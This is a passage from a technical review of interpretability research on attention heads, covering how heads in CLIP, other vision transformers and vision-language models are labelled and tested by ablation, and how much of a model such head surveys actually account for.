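Gentile and colleagues found some of the same roles without using images. They took the singular vectors of each head's OV matrix, which give the directions along which the head writes, and matched them to entries in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts. The strongest direction of L22H7 matched winter scenes, the strongest of L20H4 matched pairs ("two girls", "comedy duos"), and one direction of L21H11 matched beaches and Southern California. TextSpan had linked these heads to seasons, numbers of people and places, respectively. The agreement is encouraging, although these are chosen examples and each covers only one of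 a head's 64 directions.

### How many heads have a clear role?

Gandelsman and colleagues do not count the heads without a clear role. They suggest that these heads may have no coherent property, that the pool may lack the right captions, or that some heads make sense only in combination with others.

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, provide counts for six models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers and showed ChatGPT five heads they had labelled by hand. ChatGPT then named the property shared by each remaining head's captions. The association score is the share of heads for which people judged that at least three captions fit the name. The entanglement score measures how often heads in a model share a name.

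In the follow-up *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet. They scored five captions per head and counted a caption only if all three models agreed that it fitted.

| Model | Entanglement | At least 3 captions fit, human judges | At least 3 of 5 fit, model judges | All 5 fit, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 0.44 | 44% | 75% | 17% |
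| ViT-B-32, OpenCLIP | 0.52 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 0.50 | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B-16, OpenCLIP | 0.54 | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 0.36 | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenCLIP | 0.34 | 56% | 84% | 33% |

The last row shows the model that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled. Of its 64 heads, 28 lack a clear role by the human count, but only 10 do by the later count.

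Requiring three judges to agree should have lowered the scores, so the names probably changed too. Some of the later names are vague. In the OpenCLIP ViT-B-16, all five captions fitted the name for 13 heads, but ChatGPT had named four of these heads "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", which would suit almost any caption. One author judged 100 captions and agreed closely with the models (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.8), but this checks whether captions fit the names, not whether the names are informative.

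Madasu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger CLIP models are easier to interpret. The human scores support this, as do the shares of heads for which all five captions fit. But when language models are the judges and only three of the five captions have to fit, the large OpenAI model has a lower share than the other two OpenAI models.

### Testing the labels by removing heads

The clearest causal test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes landbirds on water for waterbirds, and waterbirds on land for landbirds. Gandelsman and colleagues read the captions for every head, picked out the heads whose captions concerned location, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five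 times, and kept the best result.

| Model | Original | Location heads removed | Best of five random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

The effect in ViT-L is large, and accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by only one percentage point. In ViT-H, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. Gentile and colleagues repeated the ViT-L test with the heads' contributions set to zero, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.9% to 68.0%. Removing only the singular vectors related to backgrounds raised it slightly more, to 70.6%. These results are good evidence that the location heads, as a group, carry information about the background, but they do not test the labels of individual heads or the labels for any other property.

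Madasu and colleagues tested labels for location by removing the heads that had them from the OpenAI ViT-B-16. The model's accuracy at naming the country in a photograph fell from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Their broader claim, that heads with consistent captions matter most, has exceptions. In the OpenCLIP ViT-B-16, removing the six least consistent heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for removing the 13 most consistent heads.

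Gandelsman and colleagues also used their decomposition to separate objects from backgrounds. They scored each patch by the dot product of its contribution with a caption for the object, then kept the patches above a threshold. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six other methods. This result supports dividing the image vector into patches, but it isn't evidence for the head labels, because the scores sum over all the heads and don't use TextSpan captions.

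### The limits of a caption pool

TextSpan can only choose captions from its pool. If no caption mentioned transparency, a head that responds to transparent objects would get some other label. If only one did, the head would still look incoherent, because its next four captions would have to be about something else. A head can therefore score well for consistency only if the pool has several captions about the property it responds to. This favoured colours and letters, because the researchers had asked for more captions about them.

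A head with a very narrow role has a similar problem even with a perfect caption pool. If its output varies mostly along one direction, such as day to night, the first caption accounts for that direction and the rest describe the little variation that remains.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) added 42 occupations and six gender and age groups to the caption pool and ran TextSpan on photographs of people at work. The captions for head L23H4 of ViT-L, which ChatGPT had named "People" in the 2025 study, now included "Gender male". Replacing the head's output with its average raised the share of female doctors whom CLIP classified as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%, but raised the share for male doctors only from 37.2% to 38.3%. This gives the more specific label some causal support. However, the images changed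 along with the pool, so the added captions may not be the only reason for the new label.

A caption can also be too specific. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looked for heads that respond to writing in a picture, then replaced the words with plain shapes or a blank border. In ViT-H-14, the signal used to identify these heads was between 0.35 and 0.39 for writing and at most 0.175 for the replacements. In ViT-B-16, solid and blank borders still gave about 0.55, so some of the smaller model's apparent text heads seem to respond to borders in general. A caption pool with many entries about letters and none about borders would hide this.

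### How the choice of captions can mislead

The label also depends on the images. In the earlier example, suppose the dataset contains only tomatoes at (2, 1) and green books at (−2, −1). The head has not changed, but "a tomato" now has a variance of 4.84, compared with 4 for "red", so TextSpan chooses "a tomato" first and "round" second. The resulting list contains no colour term, although the head's output varies more with redness than with roundness.

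The second choice shows another weakness. Once TextSpan has removed "a tomato", the remainders of "red" and "round" lie along the same line, so either would explain all the remaining variance. TextSpan picks "round" only because its remainder is longer (0.8 against 0.6), and step 3 does not correct for length. Because TextSpan is greedy, it also never replaces "a tomato" with "red" when a later choice makes that sensible.

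Variance also does not depend on sign. Once "a tomato" is removed, what is left of "round" has negative dot products with the tomatoes and positive ones with the books. A head may therefore move images away from a caption on its list even when that caption describes them.

Gentile and colleagues saw a related problem when describing singular vectors: a greedy method that aimed only for accurate reconstruction often chose unrelated concepts. Their own algorithm adds a bonus for concepts that resemble those already chosen, which makes the lists more coherent with only a modest loss of reconstruction accuracy. A language model rated these lists as highly coherent, but the bonus partly explains those ratings. Better evidence is that classification accuracy barely changed when they replaced the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions.

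Explained variance also gives little indication of how complete a label is. People usually name a head from its first five captions, which could explain most of its variation or only a small part. Reporting the share of variance that these captions explain on images TextSpan did not use to choose them would show which. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) also raises the practical objection that reading the captions takes more work as the number of heads grows.

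## Labelling heads in other vision transformers and vision-language models

Most image models have no text encoder, so there are no caption vectors to compare a head's output with. To use the same kind of label as Gandelsman and colleagues, a researcher first has to translate the head's output into CLIP's space. Models that take images and produce text have their own vocabulary, which makes labelling easier. Many surveys of these models cover only where heads attend in the picture.

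### Borrowing CLIP's text space

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) studies five image models that have no text encoder. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained to classify ImageNet images, while DINO and DINOv2 were trained on unlabelled images.

The RepDecompose algorithm first splits a model's image vector into the direct contribution $c_i$ of each head and MLP, excluding effects that pass through later layers. The formula for CLIP does not apply to Swin and MaxViT, because their heads attend only within windows or grids and the models merge patches between layers. RepDecompose instead starts from the final vector and works backwards through the model's recorded computation, splitting the vector at every linear step, such as a sum, and stopping at nonlinear ones.

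A second algorithm, CompAlign, learns a linear map $f_i$ for each component, which carries its contribution into CLIP's space. It minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \right\rVert_F$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's own vector for the same image. The first term makes the mapped contributions add up to something close to CLIP's vector. That constrains only the total, and many different sets of maps could produce the same total. The second term therefore keeps each map close to a rotation. Suppose a head's output varies by 3 units with shape and by 1 with texture. An unrestricted map could shrink the first and stretch the second until the head looked like a texture head, but a rotation keeps the proportions.

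Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the maps on DeiT, whose ImageNet classifier has a vector for each of 1,000 classes. They used TextSpan to pick the ten class names that best described each component in DeiT's own space, then repeated this after mapping to CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the rotation term and 8% with one shared map for all components. Random lists would match about 1% of the time, so the maps preserve some information, but they change most of the names. One component's original list was almost entirely things found indoors, such as "wardrobe" and "medicine cabinet". After mapping, the list still had "bathtub" and "dining table" but also "snorkel" and "red wolf".

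### Scores instead of labels

Balasubramanian and colleagues score heads separately for each property, so one head can have several properties and several heads can share one. They describe a property by a few examples, such as "sea", "forest" and "desert" for location, and take the space that the examples' caption vectors span. A component's score for location is the correlation, across images, between its mapped contribution and the whole image vector within that space.

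They checked the scores against how well each component's output tracked CLIP's own similarity to the captions. The rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.85 for ranking components by a given property, and 0.53 to 0.72 for ranking properties for a given component, so the scores are better at finding heads for a property than at describing a head. Both sides of this check use the same learned maps, so it would not reveal whether a map had distorted a component's role.

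The heads were less specialised than the CLIP results might suggest. Many components encoded the same property, especially in models trained on ImageNet. In Swin and MaxViT, individual components did not respond strongly to any of the properties, although groups of them did. The results of removing layers from the end were consistent with this. ImageNet accuracy soon fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but in the four models trained on ImageNet it reached zero only after more than half the layers were removed.

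Some specialisation exists independently of CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the scores to choose components for one property, then compared images using only those components' original outputs. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved pictures of leopards, and the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. These are selected examples, and the researchers tuned the number of components for each image.

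They also removed the ten components most specific to location and tested the models on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds:

| Model | Accuracy on the worst group, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B-16) | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Every model improved over its intact version, but the gains were not compared with those from removing ten random components. In Gandelsman and colleagues' version of the test, the best of five random removals raised ViT-L's accuracy by ten percentage points, so some of the smaller gains here may have little to do with location.

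### Head Pursuit: ranking heads by a list of words

A vision-language model such as LLaVA turns a picture into image tokens, which a language model processes along with the user's question. The surveys below cover the heads of that language model. The model's unembedding matrix has a vector for every word it can produce, so researchers can label its heads without learning a map into CLIP's space.

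Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, use these vectors to describe heads. They apply simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing, which works much like TextSpan:

1. Record a head's output on many inputs, averaged over the tokens of each, and stack the results into a matrix $H$ with one row per input.
2. Choose the vocabulary vector $D_j$ with the largest total overlap with what remains to be explained, $\arg\max_j \lVert D_j R^{\top} \rVert_1$. At the start, $R = H$.
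3. Find the combination of all the vectors chosen so far that best reproduces $H$, and set $R$ to the remaining error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 50 times.

On trivia questions, the first five words for one head of Mistral-7B were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". Another head's list was "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February".

Basile and colleagues find heads for a concept by restricting the vocabulary to a list of words, such as colours, and ranking the heads by the share of their variance that these words explain. They then multiply the outputs of the top heads by −1 to suppress the concept, or by 5 to strengthen it. As a control, they do the same to ten random sets of other heads, with the same number in each layer.

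In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing 16 heads for colour removed almost all colour words from captions of Flickr30k photographs. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Reversing the heads for sentiment or quantity had the same effect on words for those concepts. The captions kept more than 80% of their original score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. Strengthening 32 heads raised the number of words for each concept by more than 60%.

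In the paper's summary, Basile and colleagues refer to editing as few as 1% of heads. Sixteen heads are 1.6% of this model's 1,024, and the 1% figure fits better with a test on Mistral-7B, where reversing eight heads (0.8%) noticeably harmed answers that were country names and harmed other answers less. When they chose heads by the average logit of country names instead, the reversal harmed both kinds of answer equally.

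Reversing a head changes the residual stream by twice as much as removing it, so a few reversed heads may counteract a concept that many other heads contribute to. The caption test also counts words related to the list used to select the heads. Reversing a head that writes towards "pink" directly lowers the logit of "pink", but the model may still represent the sweater as pink. A test on toxic text partly addresses the concern about word lists, since toxic words not used to choose the heads also became rarer.

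The method often chose the same heads for one dataset of handwritten digits as for photographs of house numbers, and reversing either group of heads harmed recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Reversing 32 heads severely damaged classification on all six datasets tested, but reversing 16 had only a weak effect on the dataset of textures. The number of heads that matter therefore seems to vary even between classification tasks.

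### Heads that attend to the right part of the picture

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that locate the object a phrase describes. They measured attention from the last token of the phrase to the image tokens and applied two criteria.

The head must give enough attention to the image as a whole. The threshold comes from averaging each head's attention to the image over 1,000 pairs of images and phrases, sorting the heads by that average, and finding where the resulting curve bends most, which was at 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

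The attention must also be compact. They marked the patches with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring ones into regions $C_1, \dots, C_N$, and computed the spatial entropy

$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(C_n)\log P(C_n), \qquad P(C_n) = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m |C_m|}$$

The entropy is 0 for a single region, 0.74 for regions of six, one and one patches, and 2.08 for eight separate patches, using natural logarithms. For each pair, Kang and colleagues listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those above the threshold, then ranked heads by how often they appeared in these lists.

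Neither criterion measures whether a compact region is in the right place, but the ranking agreed well with the true positions of objects, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model tested. Adding up the attention maps of the top three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a correct box for 86.5% of phrases on the RefCOCO validation set, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, which was fine-tuned to produce boxes. Both criteria were necessary. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy was 87.2% with both, 23.9% with total attention alone and 31.3% with entropy alone.

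An outside program can find the location from three heads, but the model may use many more, or may make little use of these three. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for coordinates on a related dataset, it was right 2.9% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the boxes from its attention. They suggest that the heads may support the model's text only indirectly. Using five heads instead of three worsened segmentation, but this shows only that the extra maps blurred the sum.

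Other surveys define the right region differently. *SparseMM* (2025) has the model read out text in 1,000 images and credits a head when its highest attention falls on the word being read, with more credit for smaller regions. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) adapts the query-focused retrieval score to long documents that mix text and pictures. *See What You Are Told* (2025) discounts attention to sink positions within the image, which a simple total would include.

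### Counting Circuits: three filters in a row

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 784 heads, counts black dots on a white background. They combined a causal test, an attention measure and a list of words.

They measured each head's importance using 100 pairs of images that had the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three in one image and five in the other. They ran the model on one image, replaced a single head's output with its output for the other image, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers. Forty-three heads (5.5%) had an importance above 0.05.

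**Over 40% of attention on image tokens.** This keeps heads that are likely to take information directly from the picture.

HeadLens finds the words a head promotes by passing the head's output through a learned correction for its layer and then through the unembedding matrix. Che and colleagues checked the top ten words for numbers, colours and shapes.

They list detailed values for the 20 most important heads, so readers can follow the filters. The words have no fixed cut-off, so the last row below keeps heads whose top ten words include the right number for at least 20% of images.

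| Filter | Heads removed | Heads left |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 741 of 784 | 43, including the 20 listed |
| Image attention, applied to the 20 | L26H26, L26H24, L26H25, L20H5, L25H17, L20H1, L20H3 | 13 |
| Number words, applied to the 13 | L18H10, L16H1, L16H0, L22H8, L19H17, L19H24, L20H17, L22H7, L16H18 | L22H13, L23H19, L19H23, L23H18 |

The three most important heads fail the attention filter. They are in layer 26 and seem to collect a count that earlier heads have already moved out of the image tokens. Che and colleagues keep them and label them "counting aggregation heads". Discarding every head that fails the filter would remove seven of the 20 heads, which account for 53% of the total importance of the 20.

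These are the values for some of the heads:

| Head | Importance | Attention on image | Share of that attention on objects | Right number in top ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26H26 | 0.801 | 3% | 3% | 83% |
| L18H10 | 0.521 | 94% | 13% | 13% |
| L16H1 | 0.393 | 90% | 26% | 10% |
| L22H8 | 0.198 | 71% | 2% | 7% |
| L19H23 | 0.154 | 54% | 11% | 30% |
| L19H17 | 0.098 | 94% | 48% | 10% |

A head can pass the 40% filter while putting little attention on the dots. Each image has 144 squares and one to ten dots, each in its own square, so attention spread evenly over the image would put about 4% on the dots. Five of the 13 heads that pass, including L22H8, put less than that on them. L19H17 puts 48% of its attention on the dots, but the word filter removes it. The head may pass on the dots' positions in a form that does not resemble any word.

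The importance filter can also miss heads the model needs. A head that processes the question gives nearly the same output for both images, so swapping its output changes little even if the model depends on it. Testing one head at a time also misses heads that can replace each other. Che and colleagues describe a group of "visual grounding heads", mostly in layer 1, that promote words for colour and shape. They found these heads with a separate word score, and none is among the 20 most important heads.

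The count of 43 is also hard to reconcile with the list. The 20th head scores 0.054, so another 23 heads would have to score between 0.05 and 0.054. According to its caption, the list's scores come from ablation, so the count and the list may use different measures.

HeadLens needs its own control because its correction could add number words that the head did not supply. Che and colleagues train each layer's correction to turn the layer's whole attention output into the model's final answer, using counting images on which the answer is always a number. Passing a vector of zeros through the correction would show which words it produces without any head. They did compare HeadLens with an older method that trains a separate correction for each head. Heads agreed with the model's answer 41% of the time on average under the older method and 16% under HeadLens, so the older method made far more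 heads look relevant. Both methods picked out the same three heads in layer 26.

Their definition of an aggregation head also requires the top word to be the right count more than 10% of the time. With ten equally common counts, a head that always promoted "4" would be right 10% of the time, so the threshold is barely above what a head could achieve without counting. L26H25 far exceeds it, at 77%.

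### How few heads?

All of these surveys of vision-language models describe visual functions as belonging to a small share of heads, but their numbers measure different things.

| Source | Model | How the heads were selected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | top three by compact attention | 3 of 1,024 |
| Basile and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | top 16 or 32 by explained variance | 1.6% or 3.1% |
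| Che and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | importance above 0.05 for counting dots | 5.5% |
| *Attention in Space* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | importance above 0.001 for any of eight functions | under 9% |

Kang et al. and Basile et al. chose the number of heads, so their figures cannot show how many heads contribute. The other two rows depend on arbitrary cut-offs. *Attention in Space* (2026), a survey of spatial reasoning, defines the heads for each function as those before the bend in the importance curve. This rule gives a short list whenever a few heads score much higher than the rest, even if the rest have a large combined effect. If each of the 741 heads that Che et al. excluded had an importance of only 0.005, and the effects were additive, their total would be 3.7, compared with 5.3 for the 20 listed heads.

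Removing heads gives better evidence, and it suggests that short lists omit some of the heads a task needs. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranked heads separately for locating objects and for classifying them. The two groups overlapped little, yet removing the classification heads also severely damaged localization. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) found the same pattern when it removed localization heads and tested spatial relations. In both studies, removing low-scoring heads did much less harm, so the rankings are still informative.

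Whether a head seems to matter can also depend on the task. When *Process then Retrieve* (2026) removed the 20 vision heads that contributed most, the share of captions that a judge model accepted fell from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on questions about the images was 68% before and after, and rose to 72% when only five or ten heads were removed. The number of active heads can even change from word to word within one answer. *See What You Are Told* selects heads separately for each text token and finds more image-centred heads for words that depend on the picture.

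## Measuring how much of a model a survey accounts for

Che and colleagues linked 43 of a model's 784 heads to counting dots, which leaves open what the other 741 do. Some surveys try to label every head. These surveys can be judged by their coverage, the share of the model that the labels account for. For the same model, coverage can be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on what the researchers count.

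### Four ways to count

Suppose a model has four heads, and a survey sorts each head's attention into three operations. The numbers are invented.

| Head | Previous token | Induction | Duplicate token | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The survey could report any of these figures:

- The share of heads with any label. If an operation needs 0.2 of a head's attention to count as a label, A, B and C have labels, and coverage is 75%.
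- The share of heads with one sufficient label. If a single label has to account for at least half of a head's attention, only A qualifies, and coverage is 25%.
- The share of attention. The three operations hold 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of the four heads' attention, so coverage is 62.5%.
- The share of the heads' effect on predictions, which requires running the model with some heads removed.

One way to calculate the last figure is

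$$C = \frac{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{labelled}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the prediction error of the intact model, $L_{\text{none}}$ is the error after replacing every head's output with its average, and $L_{\text{labelled}}$ is the error after replacing only the unlabelled heads. If the error is 3 for the intact model, 7 without any heads and 6 without D, the labelled heads account for (7 − 6)/(7 − 3), or 25%.

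This formula tests whether the labelled heads matter, but a head may matter for a reason its label doesn't describe. A stricter test would replace each labelled head with what its label predicts, as Hayes and colleagues did with their programs.

### Naming a head after its largest pattern

A survey can label every head by giving each one the name of whichever pattern fits it best. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for the 16 heads of a two-layer model without MLPs. They wanted to know whether heads of the same type develop alike during training, so they needed a type for each head. Their procedure had three steps:

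1. Replace the head's output with its average, and find the 1,000 tokens in a sample of 100,000 texts whose predictions suffer most.
2. Compare each of these tokens with four patterns in a fixed order: induction, matching brackets, common phrases with gaps, and common phrases without gaps. The first pattern that fits explains the token.
3. Name the head after the pattern that explains the most tokens.

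By this rule, a head is a bracket-matching head if brackets explain 30% of its tokens, the two kinds of phrase explain 10% and 20%, and nothing on the researchers' list of patterns explains the other 40%. The researchers give this example and acknowledge that an unlisted pattern might explain the rest. They therefore also read examples by hand, and report that almost all of every head's tokens then fitted a pattern.

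Three heads got the bracket label. The label explained 98% of the tokens for the first head, 43.2% for the second and 23.4% for the third, so only the first would keep it if a label had to explain at least half. The test also uses only the text, so it counts a token as explained if the next token closes an earlier bracket, even if the head was attending to something else.

All 16 heads have a label partly because one type, "multigram", is a default. Five heads are previous-token, current-token or induction heads, and the researchers call the other 11, including the three bracket heads, multigram heads. The percentages also describe only the tokens for which each head matters most, and those tokens may be unlike the rest of the text.

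### Do 17–19% of heads do specialised work?

Xu claims, based on three models, that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work. In each model, Xu ranked the heads by how much their output varied during training, then counted the top-ranked heads that passed the selectivity threshold for one of six attention patterns.

| Model | Total heads | Heads examined | Heads that fit a pattern | Share of examined heads | Share of all heads |
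|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | 30 | 28 | 93% | 19.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 30 | 27 | 90% | 18.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 80 | 65 | 81% | 16.9% |

The last column is 20.8% of the column before it, because 30 out of 144 and 80 out of 384 are both 20.8%. It therefore could not have exceeded 20.8% in any model, and any success rate between 82% and 91% would have put it between 17% and 19%.

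The share of all heads that the survey accounts for depends on the cut-off. In Pythia 410M, 90% of the top 30 heads fit a pattern, as did 90% of the top 50, which amounts to 7% and 12% of all heads. The share was still rising when Xu stopped at 80 heads.

Some heads further down the list also fit a pattern. According to Xu, at least 70% of Pythia 410M's heads count as first-token heads under the same threshold. Adding the 45 heads in the top 80 that fit some other pattern brings the total to at least 82% of the model's heads. In the 124M model, 20.1% of heads are first-token heads and none of them is in the top 30, so at least 40% of its heads fit a pattern. The share of heads that fit a pattern therefore varies widely between models when all heads are counted.

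Xu's count includes 20 first-token heads in Pythia 410M and six in Pythia 160M, though attending to the first token is arguably not specialised work. Without these heads, the shares fall as the models get larger, from about 19% to 15% to 12%.

Xu has two arguments that do not depend on the choice of 30 and 80. A plot of the heads' scores in order bends at 20.8%, 16.0% and 18.2% of the heads in the three models. This is some evidence that a similar share of heads in each model has highly varied output, though it does not show what those heads do. Using the bends as cut-offs would give about 19% for the first model and roughly 14–17% for the other two.

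The other argument is that a separate method gave nearly the same figure, with about 18% of heads in these two Pythia models scoring above the noise floor for induction. But the agreement may well be a coincidence, because the two methods count different things. The second method tests only for induction, whereas the first classed only one of the 80 heads it examined in Pythia 410M as an induction head. Across models in the billion-parameter class, the second method's figure ranged from 4.7% to 27.3%.

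Xu limits the claim to models of one family and similar scale, so it covers very little, since Pythia 1B is in the same family as the two smaller Pythia models. The three models in the table also differ in size by a factor of 3.3, not eight as Xu states. The results do support the narrower claim that, in these three models, most of the heads with the most varied output fit a simple attention pattern.

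### The census of Mistral-7B

Oskin's survey of Mistral-7B counts attention as well as heads, so one can calculate its coverage in several ways. Its twelve operations apply only to the about 40% of attention that falls outside the sinks.

| What counts as covered | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Heads with a best-fitting operation | 100% |
| Heads that Oskin classes as nearly pure | 0.1% (1 head) |
| Heads classed as nearly pure or mixed | 1.9% (19 heads) |
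| Attention outside the sinks | 82.7% |
| All attention, with sinks unlabelled | about 33% |
| All attention, with "sink" as a label | about 93% |

The 82.7% follows largely from how Oskin defined the operations. Every token within 64 positions of the current one falls into some category by distance alone, and content words further back have their own category. Only distant function tokens, such as commas and articles, are left over, and they make up the other 17.3%. Making them a thirteenth operation would raise coverage to 100% without explaining anything new about the model.

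The count of pure heads depends just as much on the categories. When Oskin counts distant function tokens as an operation, 73 of the 1,005 diffuse heads become mixed. Merging the operations into four broad families turns 191 heads, or 18.7% of the model's heads, into nearly pure local heads. This share happens to fall within Xu's range.

Attention is also spread unevenly over the heads. Half of the attention outside the sinks belongs to 323 heads, and 95% of it to 860. A survey that labelled only those 323 heads could therefore report coverage of 32% by counting heads or 50% by counting attention outside the sinks.

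Oskin also measured how well some of the operations predict the model's next word. For each operation, Oskin took the 16 heads that contribute most to it and turned their attention into a simple copying rule, such as "repeat whatever followed the current word at the place these heads attend to". Oskin added each rule to a basic forecast made from word counts. Rules from heads that attend to the current token, the previous token or tokens 9–16 positions back improved agreement with the model by at most 0.08 percentage points, while a rule from heads that read distant content improved it by about 1.6 points.

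Attention is therefore a poor guide to an operation's direct effect on the next word. But a copying rule can't measure everything a head does. Heads that attend to nearby tokens may gather information that later layers need, and Oskin didn't test this by removing heads.

### First-token heads and idle heads

One explanation for unlabelled heads is that they do nothing. First-token heads are the ones usually suspected of this, and they are common in many models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, reports that they make up 52–81% of all heads in three fully trained billion-parameter-class models. None appeared in the first two layers at any training checkpoint examined.

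The share can change quickly. In OLMo 1B, it rose from 7% after 117 billion training tokens to 70% at the next checkpoint, after 264 billion. This change could raise a survey's coverage by more than 60 percentage points if "first-token" counts as a label, but would make the model look much less explained if it doesn't.

A head that attends mostly to the first token can still be active, because its output is a sum of the vectors it reads, weighted by attention. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a first token whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to a word whose vector has length 10. Its output has a length of about 2. A head that spreads its attention over ten words whose vectors all have length 0.1 would look more active, but its output could not be longer than 0.1.

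Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested twelve scores for idleness on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The scores measured attention, the vectors a head reads or the length of its output. For each score, they set the outputs of the heads that seemed most idle to zero and found how many they could remove before accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by more than 1%. These are some of the results:

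| Model | Heads removed, by attention to the first token | Heads removed, by the best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output divided by the average for its layer. It was the best score for eight models and among the top three for 13. The 12.2% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best score for each model using the same test that produced the reported result.

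Attention to the first token also gave unstable results. Flagging 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct required a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The flagged heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. The thresholds for output length were nearly the same on both tests, at 0.457 and 0.435.

The researchers chose which heads to remove separately for each input, so the 12.2% is not a fixed set of heads. A head that is idle on one text may be essential on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that is idle on Wikipedia articles but active on computer code, and removing it clearly harms predictions on code. Oskin reports that the median head in Mistral-7B puts at least 90% of its attention on sinks at only 3.8% of positions, but a quarter of the heads do so at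 more than 22.6% of positions.

A survey should therefore report idle heads separately and specify which texts they were idle on. Based on the MMLU figures, idle heads could account for about an eighth of the heads in a typical model, much less than the share most surveys leave unlabelled.

### Mixtures and functions missing from the list

Mixtures of operations probably explain more of the leftover heads. Even after Oskin merged the operations into four families, 674 of Mistral-7B's heads still combined local reading with attention to distant words. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic, which also suggests that mixtures are common, although the estimate may be too high.

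A mixed head can still be understood, as the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows. A survey that allows one label per head would count this head as unexplained or record only one of its three behaviours. Reporting how many labels it takes to account for, say, 80% of each head's attention would distinguish such heads from those that no combination of labels fits.

Giving a head a single label can also hide its contribution to another function. In Xu's study of training checkpoints, some early induction heads later became duplicate-token heads, but removing them still harmed induction. Others became first-token heads and no longer contributed to induction. A count of induction heads in the finished model would leave out both groups, even though the duplicate-token heads still contribute to induction.

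Other heads have functions that the survey did not cover. For example, Xu's six patterns do not include copy suppression or the backup heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. An ordinary list would also omit the same-set suppression that Luger and colleagues found.

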